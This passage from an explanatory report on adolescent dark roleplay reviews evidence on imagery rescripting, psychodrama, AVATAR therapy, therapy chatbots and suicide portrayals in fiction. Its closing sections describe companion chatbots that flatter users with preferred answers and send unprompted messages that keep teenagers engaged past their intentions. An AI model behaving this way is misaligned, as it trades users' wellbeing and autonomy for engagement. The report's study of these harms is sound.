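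The most impressive results come from adults. *Mental imagery in adolescent PTSD patients after child abuse* calls the effects of rescripting "astonishing" in trials with adults who had abuse-related PTSD, but concludes that researchers still need to develop and test it for adolescents with PTSD.

Most of the work with teenagers concerns depression. In *Using Imagery Rescripting as an Early Intervention for Depression in Young People*, Pile, Smith and Lau (2021) describe 37 people aged 16 to 18 who completed rescripting. Their images were mainly about failure, family conflict or being treated badly by other people, so a memory of being shut out by friends would have been typical. *An early intervention for adolescent depression targeting emotional mental images* describes a feasibility trial in schools, in which a clinical psychologist saw each student individually. The trial excluded students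 at high current risk. The sessions also trained students to recall specific memories, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of rescripting.

Pile, Tinch-Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a brief imagery-based intervention for adolescent depression*, set out the plan for a further randomised trial in secondary schools, which may provide stronger evidence. Schmaal, Paulik and colleagues (2026), in *Rescripting Suicidal Mental Imagery in Young People*, piloted the method with a higher-risk group, mainly to test whether it was feasible, acceptable and safe.

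A similar method treats nightmares. While awake, the person makes up a less frightening version of the dream and rehearses it. *Nightmare Rescripting* describes a study in which sexually abused adolescents had fewer sleep problems and post-traumatic symptoms after three two-hour sessions, but the study had only four participants.

### Taking the other person's part

In psychodrama, a person acts out the scene, usually with a group, instead of imagining it. The girl from the lunch table would choose people to play her three friends, and a trained leader would help them replay what happened.

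In role reversal, the girl plays the friend who put her bag on the chair, and someone else takes the girl's place with the tray. Answering as her friend, she may find that she can't think of a good reason for what the friend said, or that the friend sounds frightened. In doubling, a group member stands beside her and voices what she might be feeling but hasn't said, such as "I'm scared they're right about me". She can accept or correct this. At the end, the group stops acting and sits down to talk, so that she doesn't go home straight from the worst moment. Members say what the scene reminded them of in their own lives and generally avoid giving advice.

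Psychodrama has a long history, but the research on it is weak. Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal (2019), in *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research*, searched eleven years of publications and found few studies compared with other psychotherapies. *Psychodrama Group Therapy for Social Issues* reports that practitioners have mostly published case descriptions and theory. It also cites a pooled analysis of trials from 1965 to 1999, which found an effect size of 0.95, with role reversal and doubling as the most effective techniques. That would be a large effect, but with so few good recent trials, it is safer to treat it as a reason for more research than as an estimate of how much a teenager could benefit.

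The evidence on trauma is especially mixed. *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma*, a review from October 2026, found nine studies of psychodrama. Their participants ranged from adolescents in psychiatric care to women in the armed forces, and some programmes added yoga, mindfulness or medication. *Effectiveness of psychodrama on mental health outcomes based on Chinese samples* cites a review that found benefits for teenage girls. Psychodrama may well help some adolescents, but these studies can't show how much of the benefit comes from acting out the scene rather than from the leader, the group or the talk afterwards.

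Drama therapy is a broader field that also uses invented stories and characters. Some therapists run tabletop role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons* for groups of teenagers. The teenagers control the characters, while the therapist runs the story, can pause it, and discusses it with them afterwards. This may be the form of therapy closest to what teenagers already do for fun, but research on it is at an early stage.

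### A hostile figure that yields

AVATAR therapy is the closest clinical parallel to confronting a cruel character on a screen. The British psychiatrist Julian Leff invented it in 2008 for people with psychosis who hear voices that insult or threaten them. *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

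The patient first designs a face and a voice for the figure they believe is speaking to them. They then sit in front of it while the therapist watches by video from another room. The therapist can use a control panel to speak either as the avatar or as themselves. In the early sessions, the avatar repeats the voice's actual insults, and the therapist encourages the patient to answer back. The avatar might say that the patient is worthless, and the patient might reply that they won't put up with this any more. In later sessions, the avatar backs down and acknowledges the patient's good qualities. Each 50-minute session includes only 10 to 15 minutes of conversation with the avatar, and the patient takes home a recording.

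Craig and colleagues randomly assigned 150 adults in London to six weekly sessions or to the same amount of supportive counselling. On average, they were 43 and had been ill for 20 years. Garety, Edwards and colleagues then tested the treatment with 345 adults at four sites in England and Scotland (*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, 2024). Some received six sessions, some received 12 that also explored their life history, and the rest received only their usual care.

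| Trial | Measure | Advantage soon after therapy | Advantage about three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craig and colleagues, against counselling | Severity of voices (0 to 44) | 3.8 points | 1.6 points, which could be due to chance |
| Garety and colleagues, six sessions against usual care | Distress from voices (0 to 20) | 1.1 points | 0.6 points, which could be due to chance |
| Garety and colleagues, 12 sessions against usual care | Distress from voices (0 to 20) | 1.6 points | 1.1 points, which could be due to chance |

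In the 2018 trial, the advantage of AVATAR therapy shrank because the counselling group kept improving, while people who had received AVATAR therapy maintained their gains. This looks more like recovery than brief relief, but the trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much either therapy contributed. In the 2024 trial, people who had 12 sessions also heard voices less often than those in usual care, both soon after treatment and three months later.

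The 2018 paper gives an effect size of 0.8, which would be large. It seems to come from dividing the difference by the spread of scores before treatment, when everyone had severe symptoms. Dividing by the wider spread at 12 weeks gives about 0.4. In *Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy*, Opper, Henges and colleagues (2026) pooled eight trials with 978 participants and also found an average effect of about 0.4, which had fallen to 0.25 by about three months. The two trials with a low risk of bias, which had most of the participants, gave similar results.

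AVATAR therapy also compares well with an established treatment. In *Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy Compared to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Beaudoin, Potvin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 136 adults in Montreal to nine sessions of a virtual-reality version or nine of cognitive behavioural therapy, which taught them to question their beliefs about the voices. Three months after treatment, the virtual-reality group led by 0.61. In the virtual-reality sessions, the therapist could pause the scene at any point, make the avatar disappear and speak to the patient directly. After the fourth session, patients asked a friend or relative to name their good qualities, then used the list to answer the avatar in the fifth.

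Confronting a hostile figure can still be hard on people. In the 2024 trial, 82% completed the six-session version but only 58% completed the 12-session one, perhaps because the longer version dealt more directly with trauma. It also had 30 serious adverse events, such as hospital admissions, compared with 14 in each of the other groups. An independent committee didn't attribute any of them to the treatment, but it couldn't rule out a link in six cases across the two therapy groups. The longer version gave therapists more chances to notice problems, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The therapists averaged more than 11 years' experience of psychological treatment and had regular supervision.

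The results suggest that people can benefit from standing up to a figure they know is artificial. But for most of these patients the problem was the voice itself, and only about a third of those in the 2018 trial thought they knew the person behind it. If they come to fear the voice less, much of their problem is gone, whereas the girl still has to face her real friends. A treatment for survivors of sexual violence is closer to the Proxy characters that some teenagers build, because it uses deepfakes, or realistic artificial video, of the perpetrator. *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022) describes early development work with patients who had PTSD, which can't show how well the treatment works.

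### Play that changes and play that repeats

Child therapists have long treated repetition as a warning sign. Lenore Terr, an American psychiatrist, saw a kind of play in traumatised children that she called post-traumatic play. According to *Post-Traumatic Play in Child Victims of Adverse Childhood Experiences*, the child repeats the game compulsively, sticks closely to what happened, doesn't recognise the connection with the event, and gets no relief from anxiety.

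Later therapists distinguished this stuck form from post-traumatic play that changes over time. A child who has been in a car crash might smash two toy cars together every day for weeks. If an ambulance arrives one day and the driver gets out, a therapist would probably take that as progress. If the cars only ever crash, the therapist might join in and ask whether anyone is coming to help.

Small studies without control groups offer some support for this idea. In *Change during Psychotherapy through Sand Play Tray in Children*, sexually abused children built scenes with figures in a tray of sand. Later in treatment, the scenes contained safer places and people who could deal with threats. *The Non-linear Trajectory of Change in Play Profiles of Three Children* looks for similar changes in detail, but in only three children. Even if play does become safer during treatment, children may be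 playing differently because they already feel better.

The distinction is still useful for dark roleplay because it gives a parent or researcher something to look for. The lunch-table scene is literal, and if the girl plays it forty times with the same ending and stays just as upset, it resembles Terr's description. But teenagers are older than most of these children and usually know what the scene is about. They also replay stories because they like them, so repetition without distress means very little.

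### When an AI runs the session

Researchers have begun to test AI systems that deliver therapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems to test Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Therabot users improved more than the comparison group, who were on a waiting list (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025), but some of the 51% drop would have happened without it. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in.

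A chatbot may not need a therapeutic design to reduce depression. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. They found that both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments alone, with no significant difference between the two. The trial was a small pilot, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for the therapy chatbot.

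Evidence from young people is less encouraging for language models. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found the most consistent benefits from chatbots that choose among prewritten replies, while the effects of generative ones varied. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o chatbot with simulated users and clinical experts rather than patients.

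None of these chatbots plays a frightening scene. The AI system closest to exposure therapy is ImaginalExpoBot. Wang, Wang and colleagues designed it with five mental-health professionals (*Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, 2026). A user picks a situation, such as a party or meeting a new roommate, and answers questions about what they would see, hear and feel. The model turns the answers into a script and reads it aloud, so the user can listen repeatedly.

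Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 used it for two weeks, with no control group. Wang and colleagues excluded anyone with severe symptoms and had licensed therapists available. Some users said it prepared them for real events, while one complained that it "just regurgitated what I said to it". *VChatter* (2025) goes further by having AI characters act out social situations, but none of its users had been diagnosed with social anxiety disorder either.

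*AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025) reports another experiment, in which a GPT-4 chatbot replaced the human guide. The chatbot explained each task, asked participants to summarise the instructions and corrected their mistakes. This suggests a chatbot can take someone through a fixed procedure, but judging how to change a painful scene is much harder. There seems to be no published trial of AI-run imagery rescripting with teenagers.

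The most relevant system for a teenager who has fallen out with friends is designed for younger children. In *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026), 28 children aged 9 to 11 joined a simulated group chat in which a boy called Sagi refuses to invite his friend Reut to a "boys only" birthday party. A third character, Lilo, coaches the child privately, for example by praising a good message or asking the child to stop and think about how a message will feel to the others. The other characters never see abusive messages from the child.

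Sagi starts out stubborn and becomes more willing to compromise after two or three constructive messages in a row. He is a little like the yielding avatar, except that a program controls when he gives way. An experimenter stayed on the video call throughout and explained at the end that Sagi had been made difficult on purpose.

After about 18 minutes, the children felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages aimed at them. Their average rating rose from 4.9 to 5.8 out of 7. The strategies they said they would use hardly changed, however, so they may have gained confidence more than skill. The study had no control group or follow-up, and children may have given higher ratings to please the experimenter. They were also helping to settle someone else's quarrel, and one girl said she would have preferred a story about "everyone ganging up on someone".

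Research with adults gives more reason to think that this kind of practice can work. Elbaum and colleagues describe a randomised study in which adults practised difficult conversations with an AI system called Rehearsal. These adults later used more cooperative strategies in an actual conflict than people who had only received teaching materials. In a study of another system, IMBUE, practice with feedback improved confidence and skills more than practice without it. Roleplay with a character who only argues back may therefore lack an important part of the exercise, which is feedback.

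### One scene played three ways

Owen is 15. On Saturday his friends Callum, Dev and Theo went to the cinema without him, and he found out from a photo. At the bus stop on Monday he asked why, and Callum said, "We figured you'd be busy." Owen said nothing and got on the bus alone. That night he sets up three chatbot characters with his friends' names. Owen and all the replies below are invented.

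Owen could use the scene to vent. He types that he walks up to Callum and calls him a liar. Callum laughs and tells him to calm down, it was only a film. Owen types that he shoves Callum. Dev says, "This is why we don't ask you." Owen writes out everything the three of them have done to him since September, and Theo answers that nobody cares. Owen stops at ten past midnight because he is tired. By then the chatbot, playing Dev, has given him a reason for being left out that the real Dev never gave.

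For exposure, Owen would replay the scene as it happened. He types that he sees the photo, walks to the bus stop and asks Callum about it. Callum says only, "We figured you'd be busy." Owen writes that his face is hot and he is staring at the timetable, and he rates his distress at 70 out of 100. He types that he gets on the bus, then starts again from the photo. By the third time his rating is 50, and he notices that he can think about Callum's face without closing the app. In treatment, a therapist would then talk this over with him.

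Rescripting begins the same way, but after Callum's line Owen brings in his 19-year-old cousin, whom he trusts. She asks him what he needs, and he types that he wants someone to say it was a rotten thing to do. She tells Callum, "You didn't think he was busy. You just didn't ask him." Callum looks at the ground. Owen then replays the moment with her standing next to him. This time he says, "I would have come," and walks over to two people he knows from band practice.

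| | Venting | Exposure | Rescripting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's aim | To get his anger out | To face the memory until it upsets him less | To get what he needed at the bus stop |
| The friends' replies | New insults in answer to his | Only what they really said | What they really said, until someone takes his side |
| The ending | He gets tired | The scene stops where the memory does, and he repeats it | He has spoken up and has somewhere to go |

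A chatbot could produce the first version with almost no help, since each angry message prompts another. Exposure would be harder, because the model would tend to make up new lines for Callum unless Owen gave it strict instructions. For rescripting, Owen would need to know when to stop the scene and whom to bring into it, which a therapist would normally help him decide. The new ending shouldn't persuade him that Callum is sorry, because Callum may not be. If Owen wants to talk to him on Tuesday, he might get more from practising that conversation with someone who can tell him how he comes across.

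## When fiction gives distance and when it deepens a mood

Owen gave the characters his friends' names and played himself. He could instead have written about a squire called Wat, whose three companions ride off to a tournament without him. The story would still be about being left out, but Owen would be watching it happen to someone else. That might make the scene easier to bear, or he might feel just as bad.

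### Seeing oneself from outside

The psychologists Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk study self-distancing, which means viewing one's own experience as an observer would. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* contrasts it with self-immersion, in which a person relives the event from the inside. If Owen immerses himself, he imagines being back at the bus stop, looking at Callum and thinking, "Why am I so angry?" To distance himself, he could picture the scene from across the road, use his own name ("Why is Owen so angry?") or imagine looking back on it in a year.

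According to *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, immersion brings back the details of what happened and how it felt, while an observer's view leaves more room for context. From across the road, Owen might notice that Dev and Theo said nothing either, and wonder whether Callum had decided for all of them.

*The Impact of Perspective Change As a Cognitive Reappraisal Strategy on Affect*, a review, found six studies of this technique with anger. In five of them, people who took the observer's view felt less angry or upset, particularly when they thought about why the event had happened. In the sixth, thinking about "why" from the outside made people angrier and gave them more intrusive thoughts. None of the participants were patients, and in five of the studies they recalled past anger on request. In one experiment, distancing also reduced angry feelings and aggressive behaviour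 while people were angry (*Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes*).

Teenagers can do this too, though younger ones may find it harder. *Reliability and Validity of a Temporal Distancing Emotion Regulation Task in Adolescence* describes a study in which young people imagined standing further away from a distressing scene. Older participants reduced their distress more than younger ones, up to the age of about 18. A study of 6- to 23-year-olds also found improvement with age, but two other studies found no such improvement, including one in which participants imagined looking back from the future.

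Pretending to be someone else may also create distance. In a 2017 experiment by Rachel White, Kross and others, four- and six-year-olds had ten minutes to work on a dull task but could stop at any time to play a tablet game. Some children asked themselves, "Am I working hard?" Others used their own names, and a third group pretended to be a character such as Batman and asked, "Is Batman working hard?" The children playing a character spent the most time on the task, and those using "I" spent the least. In an experiment on mental flexibility, however, playing Batman helped only preschoolers who were better at understanding other people's minds, according to *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Children's Reasoning about Future Preferences*.

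These children were playing a part themselves, so speaking as a character can still give a person distance. But they played Batman, a character much tougher than the average four-year-old. The girl at the lunch table plays a character with the same tray, friends and fears as she has, and changing the character's name probably wouldn't help much. She also lacks some of the distance that a novel would give her, because the chatbot addresses the friends' insult to her rather than to a heroine she is reading about.

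Owen's squire, Wat, is further from Owen's own life, but if Wat only stands in the road and watches the others leave, he doesn't show Owen a different way to respond. Imagery rescripting is better in this respect because the boy returns to the classroom as someone older who knows what to do. The Batman experiments measured persistence and flexibility, and a child who keeps working at a boring task isn't necessarily less upset.

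### Dark material that does no harm

Many people enjoy being frightened by a horror film or a haunted house. Researchers call this mixture of fear and enjoyment recreational fear. *The role of excitement and enjoyment* reports a field study in which visitors to a haunted house wore heart-rate monitors. They enjoyed it most when their arousal rose by a moderate amount. Much of the transgressive play on the Discord server looks like this, and a teenager who runs from a chatbot playing a killer may just want a good scare.

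Horror fans don't seem to be harmed by their hobby. In 2021, Coltan Scrivner and colleagues reported that horror fans had less psychological distress than other people in a survey of about 300 adults during the first months of the Covid pandemic. Perhaps the fans had practised being afraid. It is at least as likely that people who cope well with fear tend to like horror films, so the survey is better evidence that the hobby is harmless than that it is useful.

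Experiments with drawing give a more direct test of whether dark material helps people who already feel bad. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Functional near‐infrared spectroscopy approach to the emotional regulation effect of drawing*, showed 44 students a clip from a horror film. Half then spent five minutes drawing the emotion they had felt, and the other half drew a house. Everyone then watched a relaxation video for just under four minutes. They rated how pleasant they felt from 1 to 9:

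| Group | After the clip | After drawing | After relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew their fear | 3.18 | 4.36 | 5.86 |
| Drew a house | 2.96 | 6.05 | 5.77 |

Drawing a house brought much more relief at first, but a few minutes later the groups had equal relief. But the relaxation video may have lifted everyone's mood regardless of what they drew, and the study had no group that didn't draw.

Zhang and colleagues think that expressing fear helped to release it, but their results only weakly support this catharsis hypothesis. Their evidence is that, among students who drew their fear, those whose drawings showed stronger emotion improved more while drawing. However, the correlation was higher among students who drew houses (0.71, against 0.44), and nobody had asked them to express anything. In the group that drew their fear, the students with the most emotional drawings also improved the least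 during the relaxation video.

Most of the earlier experiments they describe also favoured distraction, for both sadness and anger. In one exception, people looked at photographs of illness, death and poverty, and some then drew whatever they wanted in response. They improved more than people who copied shapes or did word puzzles, and those who drew something negative recovered as much as those who didn't. Dark drawings may help more when people choose them than when an experimenter asks for them. That would be encouraging for teenagers who choose their own scenes, but the people who drew something negative may have differed from the others to begin with.

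Zhang and colleagues also mention that people encouraged to cry at a sad film felt sadder than those who held back, a result that may be more relevant to the teenager who planned a cry before school.

### When people choose to be sad

People with depression are more likely than others to choose sad music, and it isn't clear why. In *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, Arens and Stangier (2020) played short clips of sad, happy and neutral music to 50 adults with depression and 50 without. They then asked which one each person wanted to hear in full. Of the depressed group, 51% chose a sad piece, compared with 32% of the others.

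One possible reason is self-verification, the wish to have one's view of oneself confirmed even when it is unflattering. Participants rated how much they had chosen the clip because it made them feel good and how much because it made them feel like themselves. Among those who chose sad music, depressed participants rated feeling like themselves higher, while the others rated feeling good higher.

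Yoon and colleagues had earlier come to a different conclusion. When they asked depressed people to explain in their own words why they preferred sad music, most said it was calming. Arens and Stangier point out that these participants were all female students with an average age of 20, whereas their own sample was more typical of people with depression. They also suggest that the music may have calmed the students by confirming their view of themselves, without the students realising it. That is possible, but it would be hard to disprove. For a report about adolescents, the students are also a better match in age than Arens and Stangier's sample, whose average age was 41.

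The evidence for self-verification is also weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that about 41 people chose sad music, but the statistical test of their motives corresponds to only 23. The depressed participants also did not want to be sad in general. When they rated how much they wanted to feel various emotions in daily life, happiness averaged 4.1 out of 7 and sadness 1.4.

We can't tell from either motive what the music does. *Extreme Metal Music and Anger Processing* cites research in which 15- to 25-year-olds said immersing themselves in sad music helped them process sadness and feel better. It also cites studies in which sad music left people more depressed, possibly because they ruminated while listening. Experiments also conflict. In one, sad music that people had chosen themselves worsened their mood. In a partial replication, sad music improved the mood of people who had just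 watched something upsetting, according to *Efficacy and Outcomes of a Music-Based Emotion Regulation Mobile App*.

In *Music Use for Mood Regulation*, an interview study of young people with tendencies to depression, six of the seven participants used music that matched their mood. One said that afterwards "I'm still sad but it's less heavy and it's like someone understands". Some teenagers may get the same relief from angsty roleplay, even if their mood doesn't change.

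A chatbot could serve either motive, but it can confirm a low opinion of oneself far more precisely than music can. The clips in the experiment had no words, whereas the girl at the lunch table reads that she is "kind of a lot". If she already believes this, the scene may feel truer to her than a kinder one would. A teenager who wants calm has less need of the insult and might be just as happy with a sad, quiet scene in which nobody judges her.

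### Stories about suicide

Suicide needs separate treatment because the possible harm is much greater than a bad mood. Researchers call a rise in suicides after certain portrayals of suicide the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose suicide some young men supposedly imitated. The opposite is the Papageno effect, in which stories about getting through a suicidal crisis are protective. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who thinks of killing himself but doesn't, because others help him see another way (*Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People*).

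The evidence for the Werther effect is strongest for news about real people. In a pooled analysis of 31 studies, suicides rose by 13% after extensive reporting of a death, and suicides by the reported method rose by 30%, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*.

Evidence about fiction is much thinner. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only six usable studies of suicide deaths. The two best showed a combined increase in deaths of 18% (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%), but both concerned the same programme, and two members of the review team had led them. The four weaker studies covered older television, which often mixed deaths with rescues, and only one of them found an increase. Studies of suicide attempts also suggested an increase, but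 the two best could not rule out no effect. The reviewers also saw signs that studies finding no effect on deaths had gone unpublished.

The programme was *13 Reasons Why*, a drama that Netflix released on 31 March 2017. Its main character, 17-year-old Hannah Baker, leaves tapes blaming other people for her suicide. The first season made asking for help look pointless and showed her death explicitly, in a scene that Netflix cut in 2019.

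*Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies of the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Three analyses of deaths found that suicides among adolescents rose by about 20% or more. One of these, by Jeffrey Bridge and others, found 195 more suicides than expected among Americans aged 10 to 17 over nine months, mostly because of a rise among boys.

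Daniel Romer, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). Youth suicide was already rising, and after allowing for that trend, he found that the increase among boys in April was no larger than the one in March, before the series came out. He also thought that a story about a girl should have affected girls more than boys. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that boys could identify with Hannah's distress too, and that boys account for most suicide deaths at this age. They also argued that advance publicity could have had an effect, which Romer found implausible.

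Romer's point about March is a serious problem for the largest estimate. It doesn't show that the series was harmless, because a real effect could be too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly changes. Population figures also can't show whether the young people who died had watched the series.

Surveys of viewers are also hard to interpret. In one, with more than 21,000 viewers aged 12 to 19, 59% of those with a history of suicidal thoughts said the thoughts had decreased after watching, and 17% said they had increased. But the researchers recruited only people who had finished the season, so they missed anyone who stopped because they found it unbearable. Among young people who came to a psychiatric emergency department with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, about half of those who had seen the series believed it had raised their risk. Those who identified more with Hannah had more suicidal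 thoughts. Guinovart and colleagues note that three studies emphasising benefits came from a group with indirect funding from Netflix.

The Papageno effect has better experimental support, though the benefit is small. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled randomised trials in which adults read or watched either a story about getting through a suicidal crisis or something unrelated. Among the more vulnerable participants, those who got the hopeful story scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on suicidal thoughts than those who didn't. Across all participants, the groups did not clearly differ. The trials followed people for four weeks at most, and "vulnerable" often meant only that someone scored in the upper half of the sample.

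Teenagers show some signs of the same effect. After a five-minute video in which a 17-year-old described his crisis and how he got help, viewers aged 14 to 19 had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts than a control group. Their mood dipped a little straight after the video. Four weeks later, the difference in suicidal thoughts was no longer clear, but the viewers were still more willing to seek professional help.

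These results don't transfer easily to a scene in which a teenager plays a suicidal character. She speaks for the character herself, and she may have to stop for bed at the worst moment in the scene. A hopeful ending might also influence her less when it comes from a chatbot, because the people in most of the Papageno stories had actually recovered from something and a chatbot character hasn't.

### Which features seem to matter

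| Feature | Stories and memories | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Point of view | An observer's view of one's own anger usually reduced it | Playing Batman helped young children persist; distress not measured |
| Ending | Suicides tended to fall after reports about coping and rise after harmful ones | The hostile figure yields in AVATAR therapy, but the trials tested the whole treatment |
| Coping shown | Stories of recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable adults | Practising difficult conversations helped adults, in scenes that weren't dark |
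| Control over stopping | People who watched only part of a season did worse, for unclear reasons | Therapists could pause virtual-reality sessions, but the trial didn't test this separately |
| Closeness to the user's own life | Viewers who identified with Hannah had more suicidal thoughts | Patients in AVATAR therapy face their own voice's insults, with a therapist's help |

Of these, point of view has been tested in the best experiments and coping in the most relevant ones. But nearly all of these experiments used stories that people read or watched, or memories they thought about. The interactive evidence comes from pretend play with small children, practice conversations and treatments led by therapists, and none of it tests teenagers roleplaying dark scenes alone.

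The evidence on endings comes mostly from *Is the narrative the message?*, which tracked suicides after different kinds of media report. Reports about coping usually have both a better ending and a person who acts to reach it, so it's hard to separate the effects of the two. The difference matters in roleplay. Owen learns something he can use if Wat rides to the tournament with somebody else, but not if the story ends happily because Wat's companions suddenly turn back and apologise.

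Chatbot users can close the app at any time, but stopping partway may not protect them. In a survey about the second season of *13 Reasons Why*, suicide risk rose among people who had watched only some of the episodes, while those who finished became more optimistic. Perhaps the people who stopped were already more distressed, or perhaps they missed the parts that might have helped. Children at play can also step out of the game, agree on new rules and go back in, as *Pretensive Shared Reality* describes. A teenager can do something similar if the chatbot will break character when she asks.

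When a character's life resembles the user's, the rest of the story may affect the user more, but the resemblance probably isn't good or bad in itself. Viewers who identified with Hannah had more suicidal thoughts, though they may have identified with her because they already had those thoughts. Teenagers who watched the recovery video seemed to benefit partly because they identified with the boy in it. For the girl at the lunch table, a close resemblance would make it more important whether her character ever picks up the tray and sits somewhere else.

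## How a chatbot differs as a roleplay partner

Who plays the girl's three friends may affect whether her character ever picks up the tray. A therapist or a friend from another class could play them, or the girl could read a novel with a similar scene.

| | Therapist | Friend | Novel | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | Therapist and patient agree on it | Usually nobody | The author | The user, if anyone |
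| Who ends the scene | The therapist, at a planned time | Either of them | The author | The user |
| If the distress is real | The therapist stops and asks about it | A good friend may notice but not know what to do | Nothing happens | It depends on the product, and the story may simply carry on |
| Pushback | Part of the job | Some, at a risk to the friendship | The plot ignores the reader's wishes | Often little |
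| Availability | Perhaps an hour a week | When the friend is free | Any time, until the last page | Any time, with no last page |
| Who else knows | The therapist, who can get help | The friend, who can tell an adult | Anyone who sees the cover | Often only the company that runs it |

A chatbot has some advantages over a human partner. It is available at 2 a.m., and an adolescent can keep retelling the lunch-table story without wearing anyone out. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user could say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to judge them.

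Pushback is harder to assess in dark roleplay. In Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan calls relationships with companion chatbots "frictionless" because the models tend to give users the answers they prefer. A chatbot playing a mafia boss who pulls a knife on a teenager's character is still giving her the fight she asked for, though it may not seem frictionless to her after an evening of threats. Someone who was really pushing back would ask why she has played the same fight every night this week.

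Users may also find it hard to end the scene. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, a 2025 report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, adults posing as children spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI characters. The characters answered every message, and many sent new ones when the researchers took a break. All the researchers felt some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it.

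### Teenagers who struggled to stop

Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University studied 318 posts by teenagers who worried about their chatbot use. They searched the Character.AI subreddit for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", used a language model to pick out posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, and checked its choices by hand.

The most common complaint, in 60 posts, was frustration at being unable to stop. Teenagers described strong attachment to a character in 43 posts, putting the app before everything else in 40, and losing or neglecting relationships in 24. They expressed shame in 18, and some hid how much they used the app because they expected people to judge them. Only ten posts mentioned worried family or friends.

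When these teenagers explained why they had started, they mostly gave emotional reasons. Coping with stress or distress came up in 39 posts and loneliness in 24, while creativity came up in ten and boredom in eight. Namvarpour and colleagues infer that teenagers who come to rely on chatbots are more likely to have started for emotional reasons. But they had no comparison group, and many teenagers who use the app without trouble may have started for the same reasons.

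Fifteen posts described quitting and going back. One teenager had deleted the app many times and always reinstalled it when feeling low. This fits the entrenchment hypothesis, but people also return to things that help them. Others stopped with little effort once they had new friends, a partner or other things to do, much as Quentin's use fell after he began dating.

### Identity and memory

Two of the same researchers then looked beyond Character.AI's subreddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, from September 2026, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by teenagers. One of its seven themes, covering 664 posts (about one in six), is how roleplay reshapes identity, memory and emotional life.

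Some users in these accounts described benefits. One found painful experiences easier to approach through invented scenarios, and another sometimes understood an everyday problem better after starting a new roleplay. Other users were uneasy. One had trouble telling whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat, and another was starting to resemble their characters more than they liked.

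The 664 posts also include happy accounts of motherly characters, so they don't show how many users had such problems. Nobody tested the users' memories, and teenagers' personalities change even without chatbots. A novel can also influence how a teenager talks and behaves, but its characters can't answer her or adapt to what she tells them.

The memory problem could matter for someone like Owen. In his angry version of the bus-stop scene, the chatbot playing Dev wrote, "This is why we don't ask you." If Owen later half-remembers this as something the real Dev said, he will have a new grievance. The girl at the lunch table might come to think of herself as the unwanted character she plays. Both effects are plausible but untested.

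### Trials lasting several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment on the average effects of chatbot use, which Reddit posts can't show. The 981 participants were adults with an average age of 40, and each talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

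People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, and people having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more. People randomly assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

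Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Participants also used the chatbots for only about five minutes a day on average and 28 at most, whereas Quentin spent about an hour on chatbots after school.

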